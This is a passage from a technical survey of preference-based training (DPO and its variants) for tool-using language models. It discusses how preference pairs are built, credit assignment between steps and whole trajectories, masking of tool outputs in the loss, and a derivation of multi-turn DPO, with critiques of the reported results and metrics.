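| First stage, branched attempts | Correct, with the fewest calls and lowest entropy | Incorrect, with more calls than the preferred attempt |
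| First stage, independent attempts | Shortest correct attempt | Incorrect and longer than the preferred attempt |
| Second stage, easy questions | Correct, with few calls and the lowest entropy | Incorrect, with the most calls |
| Second stage, hard questions | Correct, with the longest reasoning | Incorrect, with the shortest reasoning |

In the first stage, a question with branched attempts is hard if at most half of them are correct and easy if at least half are. With independent attempts, a question is hard if at most 40% are correct and easy if at least 70% are, and questions in between are discarded. The training data contain twice as many hard questions as easy ones. If every branched attempt at a question fails, a demonstration from the fine-tuning data becomes the preferred example, so not every pair is fully self-generated. Chen and colleagues don't explain which attempt is preferred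 when one has the fewest tool calls and another has the lowest entropy.

The first stage is meant to reduce unnecessary calls and excessive reasoning. In every pair, the dispreferred attempt has either more calls or more text than the preferred one, so the model can lower its loss by making fewer calls and writing less, without learning which calls are useful. That may be harmless on easy questions, but on hard ones it could teach the model to underuse tools and stop searching before it has found the answer.

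For the second stage, the model trained in the first stage attempts the questions again. A question now counts as hard if it has fewer than half as many correct attempts as incorrect ones. On hard questions, the longest correct attempt is preferred to the shortest incorrect one. Doing less no longer lowers the loss on every pair, because the short attempt in these pairs is the rejected one. To fit both the easy and the hard pairs, the model has to keep its work short on easy questions and continue for longer on hard ones.

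This correction is sensible but affects tool use only indirectly, because the rule for hard questions compares the length of the reasoning, not the number of calls. A long correct attempt with no searches would be preferred to a short incorrect attempt with three searches. The rule discourages underuse of tools only if long correct attempts usually contain the calls that short incorrect ones lack, and Chen and colleagues do not report how often they do.

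The Tool-Light paper gives an example of the intended behaviour. A competition problem asks for the largest real part of an expression in a complex number *z* with absolute value 4. Tool-Star's model worked it out by hand, made a sign error and answered 594. Tool-Light's model wrote a program that tried 1,000 values of *z* around the circle of radius 4, got 539.998 and correctly answered 540.

### Tool-Light's results and metrics

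The final model averages 58.0 over ten datasets, six of mathematics and four of question answering, compared with 56.6 for Tool-Star. On three of the mathematics datasets, which are small, the two models differ by a single question each, and one of those differences favours Tool-Star. The clearest gains are on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems (89.4 to 92.0), and HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article (54.7 to 57.7).

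The scores listed for Tool-Star on all ten datasets are identical to those Chen and colleagues report for their own model after supervised fine-tuning and before DPO. The two models should not match on every dataset, because Tool-Star's full method also includes reinforcement learning. The scores listed for Tool-Star may belong to the fine-tuned model. If so, the 1.4-point difference is a fair measure of what DPO added, with 0.8 points from the first stage, but it is not evidence that DPO does better than Tool-Star's reinforcement learning.

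Chen and colleagues also tested the criteria by choosing one side of the pairs at random. The average score fell to 53.6 with random preferred examples and to 53.9 with random dispreferred examples. Both are below the 56.6 that the model scored before DPO, so training on these pairs was worse than skipping DPO.

This result is easy to overinterpret. Chen and colleagues do not say whether the random preferred examples still had to be correct. If they didn't, some pairs taught the model to favour wrong answers, and the drop shows the value of correctness, not of fewer calls or lower entropy. A more useful control would have paired a random correct attempt with a random incorrect one. The results also come from single training runs, and using equal shares of branched and independent attempts, with nothing else changed, lowered the average by 1.1 points, nearly as much as DPO had raised it.

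Tool-Light's developers use two further metrics to measure tool use itself. Efficiency, which is meant to detect overuse, is

$$\text{Efficiency} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{M_i}{T_i}$$

where *M_i* is the score on question *i* and *T_i* is the number of calls. A correct answer with one call contributes 1, a correct answer with four calls contributes 0.25, and a wrong answer contributes nothing. This metric can favour the less accurate model. One that gets 60% of questions right with one call each scores 0.60, while one that gets 90% right with two calls each scores 0.45. The formula is also undefined for an answer without any calls, which is sometimes the best kind.

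Necessity is meant to detect underuse:

$$\text{Necessity} = \mathcal{M}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(N^{i}_{\text{in}} - N^{i}_{\text{co}}\big)\right)$$

For each question, *N*_in is the number of other methods that made more calls and got the answer wrong, and *N*_co is the number that made fewer calls and got it right. 𝓜 is min-max scaling, which linearly rescales the values so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1.

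A model's necessity score therefore depends on which other methods are in the comparison. Suppose a model makes two calls on a question. Adding a weak baseline that makes four calls and fails raises the model's unscaled score, and adding a strong one that succeeds with one call lowers it, even though the model's own behaviour hasn't changed.

The formula has a more serious flaw, at least as printed. If a model makes fewer calls, the number of methods with more calls can't fall and the number with fewer can't rise, so its unscaled score never goes down. The formula also doesn't account for whether the model's own answer is correct. A model that never called a tool would get the best possible score on every question, which is the opposite of what a test for underuse should show. A better measure would count the questions a model got wrong but other methods got right with more calls.

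The full method scores 0.44 for efficiency and 0.75 for necessity. Choosing the preferred examples at random lowers these scores to 0.42 and 0.63, and choosing the dispreferred examples at random lowers them to 0.41 and 0.74. The efficiency scores suggest that the full method uses calls slightly better, but the necessity scores can't show that the second stage prevented underuse. That claim rests mostly on the reasoning behind the criterion, along with the example of the complex number.

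### Choosing a suitable way to use code

Two attempts can make the same number of calls and still use the tool very differently. *Learning How to Use Tools, Not Just When* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between using code as a calculator, where the model reasons in words and has Python do the arithmetic, and using it algorithmically, where the model writes a program to solve the whole problem. To find the first ten-digit prime in the digits of π, a model should write a program that scans them. In one of the paper's examples, a model that checked ten digits at a time ran out of context.

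The other example is less convincing. A model tried to calculate 1000! ÷ (800! × 2!) directly, and Python stopped with an overflow error. Cancelling the common factors first solved the problem. The error came from Python's ordinary division, which converts the result to a floating-point number. Integer division would have given the exact answer with the same approach, so this looks more like a coding mistake than an unsuitable style.

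For each of 10,000 mathematics problems, a teacher model, Gemini-2.5-flash-lite, decided which style was more suitable, then wrote one solution in that style and one in the other. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on both solutions, then used DPO to make it favour the solution in the style the teacher had chosen.

This differs from self-generated preference pairs in two ways. First, the student writes neither solution, so the pairs may contain programs it would never produce and miss the mistakes it usually makes. Second, the label is the teacher's opinion of which style suits the problem, whereas WebThinker and Tool-Light use the results of the model's own attempts. A program that a large model writes reliably may be too difficult for a small one, which might do better with the calculator style. GPT-5 agreed with the teacher's choice of style on 98 of 100 problems,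 but agreement between two large models is not evidence about what suits the student. The instructions also had the teacher write the output of its own code, so the outputs in its solutions may not have come from an interpreter.

In a self-generated version, the student would write several solutions in each style, and the style whose code succeeds more often when run would be preferred. This would take more compute, but the labels would reflect what the student can do.

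On AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, the share of outputs containing code rose from 26.7% after fine-tuning to 50.0% after DPO. The paper's introduction mistakenly describes these figures as accuracy. The share that contained code and had the right answer rose from 6.6% to 26.7%, or from two problems to eight. Xu and colleagues do not report overall accuracy, which would include answers without code, so it may have risen by less than this.

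They also don't measure how often the model chose the better style. If it had improved at choosing, its code should have succeeded more often. The success rate of outputs with code did rise on AIME24, from about 25% to 53%, and on held-out problems from the training collection. But it stayed at about 90% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and fell slightly on GSM8K, from 98% to 97%. On those two benchmarks, the extra successes came from using code more often.

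### Confounded pairs

A preference pair is confounded if the two attempts differ in several ways, so that the label does not show which difference matters. Tool-Light's first-stage pairs are strongly confounded because the preferred attempt is correct and also shorter or made with fewer tool calls. The attempts may also differ in wording and in the websites they use, and training can lower the loss by reinforcing any of these features. It is probably easier for a model to learn to write less than to learn when a search will help.

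WebThinker's rule for two correct attempts removes correctness as a confounder but not length, since every extra tool call adds at least the text of the call and usually some reasoning about the result.

*Davinci-Tool* (2026) shows that preferred and rejected responses can be closely matched in average length. Its 1,150 pairs consist of short responses at particular points in longer tasks. The preferred responses average 68.4 tokens and 1.12 tool calls, and the rejected ones 69.9 tokens and 1.20 calls. A model can't gain much on such pairs just by writing less or making fewer calls, although individual pairs may still be badly matched.

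Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis*, propose choosing what a preference pair should teach before creating it. Their method, CAPS, starts with a written criterion such as "cite primary sources". A language model writes requests where the criterion might matter, and a pool of models writes 20 responses to each. A judge then scores every response twice from 1 to 10, first for how well it meets the criterion and then, without seeing the criterion, for overall quality.

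CAPS first checks whether the criterion matters for the request. It takes the difference in average overall quality between responses that meet the criterion and responses that violate it, and divides it by their pooled standard deviation. The result must be between 0.5 and 2. A lower value suggests that meeting the criterion makes little difference to quality or that the scores are too noisy to tell. A higher value suggests that the difference is too obvious to teach much, or that it comes from having too few distinct scores.

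The next check applies to individual pairs. Let Δ_A be the difference between the two responses' scores on the criterion and Δ_B the difference between their scores for overall quality. The attribution ratio is

$$\text{AR} = \frac{\Delta_A}{\max(\Delta_A, \Delta_B)}$$

leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. CAPS keeps pairs with a ratio of at least 0.6. Suppose the criterion is "search before stating a current price". If one attempt scores 2 points higher on the criterion but 5 points higher overall, the ratio is 0.4. Something other than the search probably explains much of the difference in quality, so CAPS discards the pair.

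Wang and colleagues tested this on general, medical and legal tasks, though not on tool use. On IFBench, a test of following instructions, Qwen3-8B scored 25.7 before training and 32.3 after DPO on 35,000 human-labelled pairs. With 20,000 CAPS pairs, it scored 35.0. Removing the attribution ratio lowered this to 31.3, and removing the check on requests as well lowered it to 28.7. On a legal benchmark, training on random pairs from the same pool of responses lowered the score from 41.3 to 33.4, while the full method raised it to 47.9. These are single training runs, but the drop from random pairs resembles what happened with Tool-Light.

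The attribution ratio can still miss confounders. It is 1 whenever the difference on the criterion is at least as large as the difference in overall quality, even if the responses also differ in other ways. In one published pair, the responses answer a request for several ways to say "thank you for your help". The preferred response lists about twice as many phrases and is therefore longer, yet the pair has a ratio of 1. The same model also scores both the criterion and overall quality, so its biases could affect both scores.

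CAPS would also be harder to apply to self-generated trajectories. It needs at least two responses that meet the criterion and two that violate it, which is why it draws on several models. A single model that almost always searches, or almost never does, would supply few usable pairs. The method also needs many scores from the judge, about 5.4 million for some 2,000 pairs in the medical experiment. Tool use should require less judging, because a program can count calls and tokens and check many answers, leaving the judge only the differences that are harder to measure.

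## Comparing whole trajectories or single decisions

Even when two trajectories match in length and number of calls, a preference pair gives each a single label, though each may contain dozens of decisions. Credit assignment is the problem of determining which of those decisions led to the result.

DPO on whole trajectories leaves this problem unsolved. The log-probability of a trajectory is the sum of the log-probabilities of the steps the model wrote, so the gradient for a pair splits up the same way:

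$$\nabla \log \pi_\theta(\mathcal{R}_w) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(\mathcal{R}_l) = \sum_k \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a^w_k \mid h^w_k) - \sum_k \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a^l_k \mid h^l_k)$$

Here *a_k* is the model's *k*-th step, including its reasoning and any tool call, and *h_k* is everything in the context before it. One weight multiplies the whole expression, so training pushes up the probability of every step in the preferred trajectory and pushes down the probability of every step in the other. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2024) traces this to DPO's derivation, which takes a condition that should hold at every step and keeps only its sum over the trajectory.

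In a new winning attempt at the *Finding Nemo* question, the model might first try to open a web address it has guessed and get an error, then find the park and its ZIP code by searching. The losing attempt is C from before, in which the model finds the park but guesses the city.

| Attempt | Step | Good step? | Direct effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning | Opens a guessed address, gets an error | No | More probable |
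| Winning | Searches the agency's records, finds the park | Yes | More probable |
| Winning | Looks up the park's ZIP code | Yes | More probable |
| Losing | Searches the agency's records, finds the park | Yes | Less probable |
| Losing | Assumes the park is in St. Petersburg | No | Less probable |

Training pushes two of the five steps in the wrong direction. With enough pairs, some of these errors average out. A useless call that appears equally often in winning and losing attempts gets pushed both ways, while a harmful one appears more often in losing attempts and becomes less probable overall. So whole-trajectory labels can work, but it takes many pairs to separate the decisions that affect the outcome from the others in the same attempt.

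### Failed calls in correct attempts

Failed calls are common even in attempts that succeed. Zhang, Song and colleagues (*PRUNETIR*, 2026) ran Qwen3-8B on the AIME24 problems with a code interpreter and counted the calls that returned an error message. Correct attempts contained 2.0 such calls on average and incorrect ones 14.6. The medians were 1 and 4, so a minority of attempts with very long runs of failures account for much of the gap between the averages.

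These counts suggest that whole-trajectory labels discourage failed calls on average, because losing attempts contain more of them. But at least half of the correct attempts also contain a failed call, and training on those attempts would reinforce it.

The counts alone don't show that failed calls cause wrong answers, since hard problems could produce more of both. Zhang and colleagues also tested an intervention that needs no training. Once the model has repaired a failed call, their program deletes the failed tries and error messages from the context. If two further tries fail, the program returns to the point before the error and has the model write a new call. After two such restarts, it has the model continue without tools for a while. Accuracy on AIME24, averaged over 32 runs, rose from 62.1% to 72.7%, and the number of calls fell from 7.7 to 4.2. Long runs of errors therefore seem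 to cause some of the harm, although part of the gain may come from the restarts.

A developer might not want to discard every attempt with a failed call, because the correction that follows is worth learning. In *ToolACE-R*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues include some supervised fine-tuning examples that show a model's first try at a call followed by the correct call. They compute the loss only on the correct call, so the model sees the mistake without being trained to reproduce it.

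### Pairs that share a prefix

A more direct solution is to compare two decisions made at the same point. The two attempts share a prefix (the same task, reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs) and then differ in the next step. The loss for such a pair is the ordinary DPO loss, with the prefix as the prompt.

DPO does not directly raise or lower the probability of a prefix that both trajectories share. The prefix has the same log-ratio in both, so it cancels from the difference, as *Z*(*x*) did in the derivation of DPO. In the example above, a fork placed just after the model found the park would compare looking up the ZIP code with guessing the city, without penalizing the search that found the park.

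Tool-Light uses entropy-guided branching to produce attempts with a common prefix. An older way is to reuse existing search trees. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Tool-Augmented Large Language Models*, did this with ToolBench, a collection of ChatGPT's attempts at tasks that involve more than 16,000 web services. ChatGPT had used depth-first search, going back to an earlier point and trying something else when an approach failed, so each record is a tree with failed branches leading off the successful path. Earlier training had used only the successful paths.

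Chen, Wang and colleagues build a preference pair at each point where a failed branch leaves the successful path. They prefer the next step on the successful path to the first step of the failed branch. In one published pair, a user wants a product's details, reviews and offers, and the model already has the details and reviews. The preferred step requests the offers, and the rejected step requests the details again.

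This produced 69,393 pairs, and they used a sample of 8,202 to train a version of LLaMA-2-7B that they had already fine-tuned on successful paths. The resulting model, TP-LLaMA, learned only from ChatGPT's attempts, not its own. Its average pass rate over six sets of tasks was 0.65, compared with 0.53 before DPO, and its average number of steps fell from 32 to 23.

A "pass" means only that the model ended with a final answer instead of giving up, and that the answer contained no apology or similar phrase. Under a later definition, a language model also judges whether the answer solves the task. By that measure, the pass rate rose from 0.29 to 0.36 with one version of GPT-3.5 as the judge, and from 0.50 to 0.53 with another. Chen, Wang and colleagues also chose the amount of training data after small trials that included at least one of the test scenarios, which may have slightly inflated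 the result. They argue that step-level pairs should generalise better than pairs of whole paths, but they don't test the two against each other.

The labels can also be wrong, because a branch may start with a good step and fail at a later one. Labeling that first step as worse than the alternative repeats the credit assignment problem on a smaller scale.

### Wrong argument values

Some mistakes involve only a small part of a step. In *iTool*, Zeng, Ding and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on growing amounts of synthetic tool-use data and found that its gains shrank sharply after the first 30% of the data. Most of the remaining errors were wrong argument names or values in otherwise correct calls.

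Their method, iTool, looks for these errors with Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from programs that play board games. The tree starts from the user's request, and each branch adds a short fragment of the response, which can be as small as one argument. At a point *s*, the search follows the fragment *a*, leading to the point *s′*, with the highest value of

$$Q(s, a) + c\, p(a \mid s)\, \frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1 + N(s')}$$

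*Q* is the estimated value of the fragment, *p* is the probability the model gives it, *N* is the number of visits to a point in the tree, and *c* is a constant. The first term favours fragments that have scored well, and the second favours probable fragments that the search has rarely tried. When a response is complete, the search passes the response's score back up the tree and updates the values along the way. The score combines correctness with the model's confidence that the response is right.

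At each point in the tree, the fragment with the highest *Q* becomes the preferred response and the one with the lowest the dispreferred. Suppose a user asks for the temperature in Paris in Celsius, and the model has written a weather call up to the unit. The pair is then "celsius" and "fahrenheit", and the correct tool name and city are in the shared prefix.

Zeng, Ding and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on such pairs from its own output, choosing the 10% of examples whose correct responses the model found least probable and repeating the process with the updated model. They used SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference policy and divides each log-probability by the length of the response. These are its scores on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a standard test of tool calls:

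| Training | Simple tools | Complex tools contributed by users | Multi-turn tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2 | 57.9 | 11.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 88.9 | 75.0 | 17.4 |
| Fine-tuning from easy to hard examples | 88.4 | 75.8 | 19.7 |
| The same, then tree-search pairs | 88.8 | 78.3 | 23.8 |

The pairs add 2.5 points on complex tools and 4.2 on multi-turn tasks, but very little on simple ones, where the model already did well. This fits the idea that they correct specific errors, but the control experiment is weak. It replaced tree search with four sampled responses and paired the most probable with the least probable, regardless of which was correct. Its lower scores could therefore come from bad labels, and may not show that small fragments make better pairs than whole responses.

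Argument errors also may not need preference pairs. ToolACE-R gives partial credit for arguments and uses it to choose examples for repeated fine-tuning. For a call to the right tool, the score is the number of matching arguments divided by the number of distinct arguments in the two calls. If the reference is Paris and Celsius and the model writes Paris and Fahrenheit, one of three distinct arguments matches, so the score is 1/3. ToolACE-R averages the score over eight tries and subtracts the average from 1 to get a difficulty between 0 and 1. It then drops examples that the model always gets right and those with a difficulty of 0.9 or more.

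ToolACE-R scored 81.7 on BFCL's complex tools, and iTool scored 78.3. Both started from the same Llama model and used training data from the same collection, but the comparison is rough because the two groups used the benchmark at different dates and ToolACE-R trained only on single-turn calls. Still, repeated fine-tuning looks competitive for errors that a program can find by comparing a call with its reference.

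### Labelling a decision by how it ends

When no reference call exists, the end of the task can supply the label. *Davinci-Tool*, whose short, closely matched pairs appeared in the previous section, is the clearest recent example. Its developers first fine-tuned Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct on 30,395 demonstrations collected with a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The fine-tuned model then produced its own preference data in simulated environments that a program can restore to an earlier state:

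1. The model attempts a task, always choosing the most probable next token. The program saves the state of the environment before up to ten of its decisions.
2. At each saved point, the program restores the environment and samples two alternative decisions from the same model.
3. The model continues from each alternative to the end of the task, again choosing the most probable token each time.
4. A program checks whether each attempt met all of the task's requirements. If one decision led to success and another to failure, they form a pair, with at most one pair per saved point.

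The loss includes only the decision. The continuation is used only to label that decision, so training does not reinforce the other steps in a successful trajectory. The shared context averages about 3,340 tokens, far more than the responses.

In *Davinci-Tool*, training on the 1,150 pairs raised the model's score from 85.1 to 88.2 on τ²-bench, a test of simulated customer service, from 60.6 to 62.8 on BFCL's multi-turn tasks, and from 52.8 to 56.2 on MCP-Atlas, which uses real tool servers. Fine-tuning had already added 30 to 36 points on each benchmark. The MCP-Atlas gain amounts to three tasks out of 89. On BFCL, the model solved 17 more tasks out of 800, 16 of them in the category where the user leaves out a necessary argument. That is a small but plausible improvement in one kind of decision. *Davinci-Tool* reports no version trained on whole-trajectory pairs, so the experiment doesn't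 show that decision-level pairs were the better choice.

Labels based on a single continuation are also noisy. Suppose one decision leads to success 80% of the time and the alternative 40% of the time, with independent outcomes. The better decision alone succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and the worse one alone with probability 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. Among pairs where only one decision succeeds, one in seven therefore has the wrong label. With success rates of 60% and 50%, two in five do. Sampling several continuations from each decision would reduce these errors but require more compute.

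Cutting the continuation short would save computation but could bias the labels. *Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (2025) analyses this trade-off for whole trajectories, single steps and groups of steps. In its analysis, judging a step by everything that follows gives an unbiased label, but judging a short group only by its own rewards does not, because that leaves out later consequences. For example, a quick search that returns a misleading page might look fine until three steps later.

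### Finding the step that ruined an attempt

Saving ten points along every attempt is wasteful if only one decision caused the failure. In *Learning from the Irrecoverable*, Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) look for the first irrecoverable step, which they define as the earliest step after which the model can no longer reach the right answer. In a preliminary experiment, they took questions on which the model had failed, corrected one step and had it try again from there. Correcting the first irrecoverable step led to the right answer in many more attempts than correcting an error chosen at random.

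The ELPO method finds the fatal step by binary search. It keeps the first half of a failed attempt and has the model write new endings. If any ending succeeds, the fatal step must come later, and if none does, it must have come already. ELPO then halves the remaining stretch and repeats the test. An attempt with 16 tool calls needs about four tests instead of 16.

ELPO uses the results in reinforcement learning instead of DPO. Each step's advantage gives equal weight to two comparisons, one between branches from the same point and one between complete attempts at the question. Training can also lower the probability of the fatal step, and of what followed it, by more than the usual per-update limit.

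Qwen2.5-7B averaged 60.7 over seven benchmarks of mathematics, science and code with the method that finds the fatal step, compared with 51.2 with GRPO, which gives every step in an attempt the same credit. Every method used 16 attempts per question. DemyAgent, the strongest earlier method, averaged 59.4 without finding the fatal step, so most of the improvement over GRPO doesn't require finding it. On Qwen3-4B, the lead over DemyAgent was 0.7 points.

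The search can also easily go wrong because ELPO generates only one to three endings per probe. If the model would succeed from a given point one time in five, three endings all fail 51% of the time, and the search then looks for the fatal step too early in the attempt. Liang, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say they haven't systematically tested the method on open web search, where tool outputs are less predictable.

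The search itself doesn't require reinforcement learning. When it works, it finds a point from which one ending succeeded and the original next step led only to failure, which provides what a step-level preference pair needs. *BranPO* (2026) explicitly connects another reinforcement learning method to DPO. When two branches share a prefix and one ends better, that method's update has the same form as a DPO comparison of their endings.

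### Local gains and whole tasks

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) compare the two kinds of pairs most directly in *Skill or Skip?*. In a text simulation of household tasks, they trained Qwen3-8B to decide when to use "skills", stored procedures that a model calls much as it calls a tool. For step-level pairs, they forced the model to use a skill in one branch and skip it in the other, then ran both branches to the end. They preferred the branch that succeeded, or the shorter one if both did. For whole-trajectory pairs, they matched successful attempts with failed ones. The model generated all the attempts itself.

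After one round, training only on whole trajectories gave a success rate of 75.0%. Training only on forks at skill calls gave 80.5%, but the model then made 4.29 skill calls per task, and 58% of them failed to run. Three rounds of training on both kinds of pairs raised the success rate to 10.9 points above that of the untrained model with skills. Skill calls fell from 2.55 to 0.44 per task, and every call ran.

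Each comparison behind the step-level result covered only one call, and calls that each look good locally can still add up to poor behaviour over a whole task. Whole-trajectory pairs cover the combined effect, but they can't show which call caused it.

Step-level pairs also can't correct a mistake made before the fork. If a model starts a long calculation by hand instead of writing code, a comparison at the tenth step can improve the arithmetic but can't change the choice of method. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) therefore trains in two phases, first on pairs that compare the best strategy with the alternatives, then on pairs that compare good and bad executions of the same strategy.

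### The cost of step-level labels

Whole-trajectory labels need only a check of the final result, and the same attempt can be used in many pairs. Davinci-Tool's procedure runs up to 21 attempts per task, counting the branches, and yields at most ten pairs. If a model made 21 independent attempts and ten were correct, pairing each correct attempt with each incorrect one would give 110 whole-trajectory pairs. These pairs would overlap heavily, so the model would learn much less from them than from 110 separate pairs, but they would need no extra labeling.

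Many forks also produce no pair because both branches end the same way. Chen, Lin and colleagues found that access to skills made no clear difference to the outcome in about 78% of their paired attempts. Tree search takes a lot of compute even for short calls, and each iteration of iTool took seven hours on eight V100 GPUs.

Some tools make it harder than others to restart a trajectory from the middle. A search engine or a calculator changes nothing in the outside world, so copying the text so far, including tool outputs, is usually enough. A code interpreter may need to run the earlier code again. If a call has cancelled a booking, the booking must be restored before the model can try something else. Davinci-Tool took its pairs only from synthetic environments its developers had built with saved states and automatic checks.

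Matching steps from finished attempts avoids having to restore the environment to an earlier state. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes doing this for a model that operates web pages, using trajectories from Claude. It groups steps by the page's address, contents and goal, then pairs an action that an automatic checker passed with one it failed in the same situation. For example, if the goal called for high priority and one attempt set it to low, the checker's verdict is enough for a label without running the task to the end, although the label's accuracy depends on the checker's.

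Tang also builds pairs from finished attempts, but accepts a looser match. Two situations count as compatible if they concern the same record and the same pending goal, and at least 40% of the fields known in either are known in both. Tang then places the failed attempt's action after the successful attempt's history, although the model never took that action there. An action that was wrong after one history may be reasonable after the other, for instance if the customer has confirmed a cancellation only in the second. Tang screens pairs against the benchmark's annotations of correct actions, which most real tasks don't have.

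## The training loss when a trajectory contains tool outputs

The DPO loss given earlier assumes that the policy wrote every token of *y_w* and *y_l*. This is true of a chat reply, but two attempts at the *Finding Nemo* question also contain search results, which the policy did not write.

*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi and colleagues, 2024) derives a version of DPO for trajectories that contain tool outputs, called multi-turn DPO (M-DPO), and uses it to train models that solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter. The formula sums the log-ratios over only the tokens the model wrote. The derivation also shows when this formula is wrong.

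### Masking

The training program skips tool outputs by giving every token a mask of 1 or 0 and computing the loss only on tokens with a 1. In *What Broke & Why*, the model's thoughts, tool calls and final answer get a 1, and tool results and retrieved passages get a 0. Tokens with a 0 stay in the context. For example, *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a model to query databases, leaves the returned rows out of the loss but keeps them visible for later steps. Including the rows in the loss would also teach the model to recite the contents of particular databases.

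An example shows what goes wrong when tool outputs aren't masked. Suppose a model solves a problem in one attempt, but in another it writes a faulty loop that prints 1,000 tokens of numbers, then gives a wrong answer. After some training with β = 0.1, the model's own tokens have a log-ratio of +2 in the preferred attempt and −1 in the dispreferred one. The model has also become about 5% less likely to predict each token of the printout, which adds about −50 to the dispreferred log-ratio if the loss includes the printout. The preferred attempt's tool output is short, and its probability hasn't changed.

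| Version of the loss | Log-ratio, preferred | Log-ratio, dispreferred | Scaled margin | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked | +2 | −1 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Unmasked | +2 | −51 | 5.3 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

Without the mask, the loss on this pair is close to zero and the gradient weight is about 85 times smaller than it should be, even though the model's own choices have hardly changed. At the start of training, the gradient weight is 0.5 with or without the mask, but the unmasked loss updates the model in the wrong direction. If the model wrote only 200 of the losing attempt's 1,200 tokens, five-sixths of the tokens that the unmasked loss makes less probable are numbers printed by Python.

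*Tool-Star* tests the same mistake in reinforcement learning. Without the mask, the reward of a 3-billion-parameter model quickly collapsed to −1, the score for a badly formatted call. Earlier experiments with a single tool had not shown this collapse, and *Tool-Star* suggests that feedback from several tools makes training less stable.

### One tool call, solved backwards

Masking determines which tokens count towards the loss, but it doesn't guarantee that the resulting loss leads to the best policy. In the original DPO derivation, the best policy is the reference policy with its probabilities shifted towards high-scoring responses. If the same formula is applied to whole trajectories, it also shifts the probabilities of the tool outputs.

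Suppose a search returns a useful page half the time. The reference policy answers correctly 90% of the time after a useful page and 20% of the time after a useless one. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. With β = 1, 65% of trajectories in the tilted distribution contain a useful page. Training cannot produce this distribution, because the search engine still returns useful pages only half the time.

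Xiong and colleagues therefore treat the trajectory as a series of decisions. The first state is the task *x*. At step *k*, the state *h_k* is the model's context, and the model writes an action *a_k*, which includes its reasoning and any tool call. The tool returns an observation *o_k*. The next state, *h_{k+1}*, consists of *h_k*, *a_k* and *o_k*. The policy should maximise the expected score of the trajectory, minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy at each of the model's steps. Training can change the probabilities of the actions but not those of the observations.

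With a single tool call there are two actions, the call *a*₁ and the answer *a*₂. The solution starts from the end. Once the tool output is in the context, only the answer remains, so this is the ordinary DPO problem with *h*₂ as the prompt, and the best policy for the answer is the reference policy tilted by exp(*r*/β). The best value that the objective can reach from this point on is

$$V_2(h_2) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{a_2 \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\exp\left(\frac{r(h_2, a_2)}{\beta}\right)\right]$$

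In the search example, this value is 0.93 after a useful page and 0.30 after a useless one. The model has to write the call before it sees the page, so the value of the call is the average over the pages that might come back:

$$Q_1(x, a_1) = \mathbb{E}_{o_1}\big[V_2(h_2)\big]$$

Here that is about 0.62. The best policy for the call is again the reference policy tilted by exp(*Q*₁/β).

### The general loss and its condition

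For a trajectory with *K* steps, the same calculation runs backwards from the last step to the first:

$$Q_k(h_k, a_k) = \begin{cases} r(h_K, a_K) & \text{if } k = K \\ \mathbb{E}_{o_k}\big[V_{k+1}(h_{k+1})\big] & \text{if } k < K \end{cases}$$

$$V_k(h_k) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\exp\left(\frac{Q_k(h_k, a)}{\beta}\right)\right], \qquad \pi^*(a_k \mid h_k) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_k \mid h_k)\, \exp\left(\frac{Q_k(h_k, a_k) - V_k(h_k)}{\beta}\right)$$

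The last formula says that β log(π\*/π_ref) equals *Q_k* − *V_k* at every step. Adding up all the steps and solving for the score gives

$$r = \beta \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log \frac{\pi^*(a_k \mid h_k)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_k \mid h_k)} + V_1(x) + \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \Big(V_{k+1}(h_{k+1}) - \mathbb{E}_{o_k}\big[V_{k+1}(h_{k+1})\big]\Big)$$

The first term contains only the model's own steps. The second depends only on the task, so it cancels when two attempts at the same task are compared. The last term measures luck, meaning how much better or worse each tool output was than the average output the call could have produced. If the history fully determines every output, there is no luck and this term is zero. Putting what remains into the Bradley-Terry model gives the M-DPO loss:

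$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{M-DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \sum_{k} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a^w_k \mid h^w_k)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^w_k \mid h^w_k)} - \beta \sum_{k} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a^l_k \mid h^l_k)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^l_k \mid h^l_k)}\right)\right]$$

(In the paper's printed equation, the preferred and dispreferred terms are the wrong way round, so minimising it as printed would train the model to favour the worse attempt.)

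A shorter derivation of the same formula puts the probability of each whole trajectory, including tool outputs, into the ordinary DPO loss. The tool's probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel. But this derivation doesn't show that the formula needs a condition.

The condition fails in the search example. Suppose two attempts make the same search, but one gets the useful page and answers correctly, while the other gets the useless page and answers wrongly. Their scores differ by 1, but luck accounts for 0.64 of that (+0.32 for one attempt and −0.32 for the other). Under the best policy, the scaled log-ratios would account for only the remaining 0.36, but M-DPO treats the whole difference as a result of the model's choices. The search is the same in both attempts, so its log-ratio cancels, and training lowers the probability of the answer that followed the useless page,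 even if that answer was the most sensible guess. A pair that forks after the tool output avoids this error because both responses follow the same page.

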